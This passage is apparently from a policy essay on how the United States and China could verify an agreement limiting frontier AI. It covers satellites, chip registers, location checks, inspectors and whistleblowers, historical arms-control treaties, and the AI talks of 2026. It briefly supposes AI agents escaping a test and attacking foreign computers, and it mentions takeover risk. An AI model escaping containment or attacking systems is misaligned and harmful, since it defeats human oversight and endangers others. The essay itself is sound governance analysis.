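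Vaynman and Volpe suggest that countries manage what others do with AI instead of which systems they possess. A government could then watch for effects, such as a cyberattack, without reading anyone's code. They admit that the government could respond only after the damage was done. That may be acceptable for a cyberattack, but nobody would be able to respond after a takeover.

### What the proposed checks can find

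*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work of checking an agreement into three tasks, and no single check does all of them. The tasks are watching the chips that countries have declared, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden ones.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large data centres | Small sites, and what any site is doing | In use |
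| Chip registers | Where new chips go | Chips sold earlier | Feasible if chipmakers and governments cooperate |
| Location checks | Chips that have left their declared site | What the chips are doing | Close to ready |
| Devices in or beside chips | Undeclared work on known chips | Unknown chips | Needs research |
| Inspectors and cameras | Tampering and undeclared work at known sites | Hidden sites | Long used for other technologies |
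| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that staff know | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Ready |

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. The research organisation Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company documents to locate sites containing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could do better. A country might divide a secret project among ten sites of just under 10 megawatts each, which would give it nearly 100,000 chips. But each extra site is another chance to make a mistake. If spies had only a 10% chance of noticing each one, they would still have a 65% chance of noticing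 at least one of the ten.

A register would track each new AI chip from the factory to the data centre. Few companies would have to take part, because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the special memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the key suppliers register their factories with a central verifier. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could already track new chips well enough, and could halt production if tracking failed. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, and China might be reluctant to let foreigners monitor its chipmakers.

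Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI couldn't match 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips to a particular company. It attributed about 1.1 million of these to China and the rest to smaller firms and unknown owners. Under an agreement, each country would therefore have to start by declaring its chips, and the other would have to decide whether to believe the total. The longer governments wait to set up a register, the more untracked chips there will be.

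A location check times a chip's reply to a message from a trusted computer. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains that manufacturers could automate these checks through a firmware update. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory for advanced chips that American companies export. The bill is meant to stop smuggling to China, so only the United States would learn where the other country's chips were. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, treats such tracking only as a supplement, because owners could decline the update.

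Governments would need devices inside or beside chips to find out what the chips are doing. Security features in a chip could record what it runs. External devices could copy the data passing between chips, or measure the chips' power use and compare it with the work the owner has declared. Baker and colleagues expect that a clever cheat could get round all of these until researchers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, such as meters on chips and proof of how a model was trained, were still at the research stage.

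Both countries would also have to trust the devices. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied installing. Neither government is likely to trust the other country's chips to verify compliance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that goes into and out of a group of chips, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This method provides evidence only about declared chips, so undeclared ones would require other checks.

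Inspectors need less new technology. Regulators have kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests permanent auditors at AI companies. Cameras could show whether anyone had added, removed or altered chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none ever has. This suggests that governments may hesitate to use even the powers they have.

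Sending inspectors would raise the strongest objections about secrecy. An American company won't want a Chinese official near a model that China would like to copy. Scher proposes that AI review a company's code and report only possible violations. But inspectors would have to make sure that the review happened and that nobody had tricked the AI. Coe and Vaynman suggest neutral inspectors, although the United States reportedly used the United Nations inspection team in Iraq for spying.

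Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes are the closest to ready. An American programme for financial crimes pays informants 10–30% of the money the government collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher adds that a country could offer asylum to informants and their families. How well such programmes work depends on how many people know the secret. If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of reporting a project in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. If AI does most of the work and only 50 people know, the chance is 5%.

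Research is even harder to monitor than large training runs. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small. But researchers need bigger experiments to learn which ideas work at scale, and those are easier to detect. Scher also expects a legal ban to cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this estimate speculative.

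The remaining research matters because it makes hidden projects smaller. Suppose that training a dangerous system takes a 1,000-megawatt data centre today, and that better algorithms cut the power needed to a third each year. After a little over four years, the project would fit into 10 megawatts, where satellites might miss it. If a ban slowed this progress to a tenth of its speed, the same reduction would take about 42 years. So an agreement that limited data centres but ignored research could work at first and then fail.

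Baker and colleagues want several largely independent checks, so that each might catch what the others miss. Three independent checks that each find half of all violations would together find 87.5%. But a hidden site could escape registers, meters and inspectors, leaving only spies, satellites and whistleblowers to find it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will be the first task to become impossible as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

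Katzke and Futerman think political will is a bigger obstacle than technology. They may be right about a large, obvious breach, since the United States and China could probably each detect a new data centre the size of a small city. They are less convincing about a hidden breach inside a data centre both sides already know about. The two obstacles reinforce each other, because leaders won't accept burdensome limits if they think cheating is easy, and won't spend much on better checks if they don't expect an agreement.

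### Germ weapons and missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It had no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation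 in 1992.

This is a poor record for whistleblowers. If each of those tens of thousands of people had even a 0.1% chance of speaking out each year, the secret would probably have come out within a month or two. Soviet scientists had much more to fear than a financial informant in the United States, and many knew about only a small part of the work.

The United States gave up its germ weapons in 1969, but Soviet officials didn't believe it. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet germ weapons program Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. In the same way, a sincere American decision to hold back on AGI might have no effect on China, because China would have no way to check it.

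Verification worked much better for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. Satellites couldn't keep track of these missiles, because their launchers could move at night. Coe and Vaynman describe how the United States first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. In the second round of talks, the two sides found a way to reveal less by giving inspectors access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was banned without revealing how the permitted ones worked. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

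The treaty combined verification with commitment, because a country that wanted its missiles back would have had to build them again. The inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

Inspectors can count missiles as they leave a factory, but AI has no equivalent checkpoint yet. A company can copy a trained model in minutes and improve it without moving anything. In this respect AI is closer to germ weapons, which also use ordinary equipment and leave little to photograph. But AI developers need large numbers of advanced chips from a handful of factories, while growing anthrax required nothing so scarce. Chips are therefore the best place to begin verification, especially while frontier training still requires so many.

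### What the two governments agreed in 2026

By mid-September 2026, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Axios reported that on 25 September, after they met, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

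US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the talks cover safety, risk management, model testing and human oversight of critical decisions. According to Mint, an Indian newspaper, he said the two countries had to cooperate to prevent technological risks and misunderstandings, but that fundamental differences remained and they would keep competing.

Trump and Xi met again at the Shenzhen summit in November. Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but the American broadcaster VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House published a narrower understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

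Without a text, it is hard to know what either leader promised in Shenzhen. An officer who approves a hundred targets a minute on a computer's advice is involved in the decision but isn't really making it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments defined which decisions people must make. He added that the Chinese military wants AI partly to decide faster than its enemies. Neither country could check the other's compliance from outside, because software that requires human approval in peacetime could operate without it in a war.

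The incident channel is easier to test, since each government will find out whether the other answers. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Chinese computers, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the attack wasn't deliberate. The talks about testing models could also help the two countries agree on what dangerous capabilities look like, which they would need to do before limiting them.

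But two governments can manage incidents together while they race. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union went on to build more than a thousand long-range missiles. None of the reported understandings of 2026 limits chips, training runs or AI research, or sets a date for such limits. So neither government has yet made a promise to hold back that the other could verify.

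The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks for tools to pace AI development. Registers, meters and inspections would be among the most useful, because they would let each country slow down with less fear that the other was secretly going ahead. A government could fund these tools without deciding to use them, so supporting the letter's request doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

An American law would be a stronger signal, because China could read it and watch whether American companies obeyed it, and a new president couldn't cancel it alone. After Alexandr Wang published his warning in November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but for now this is one representative's demand. A smaller first step would be a trial in which each country opened one data centre to the other's inspectors. Baker and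 colleagues recommend pilot programmes, though not this specific one. Engineers could use the trial to find out how much inspectors need to see, and both governments would learn whether they could accept showing that much.
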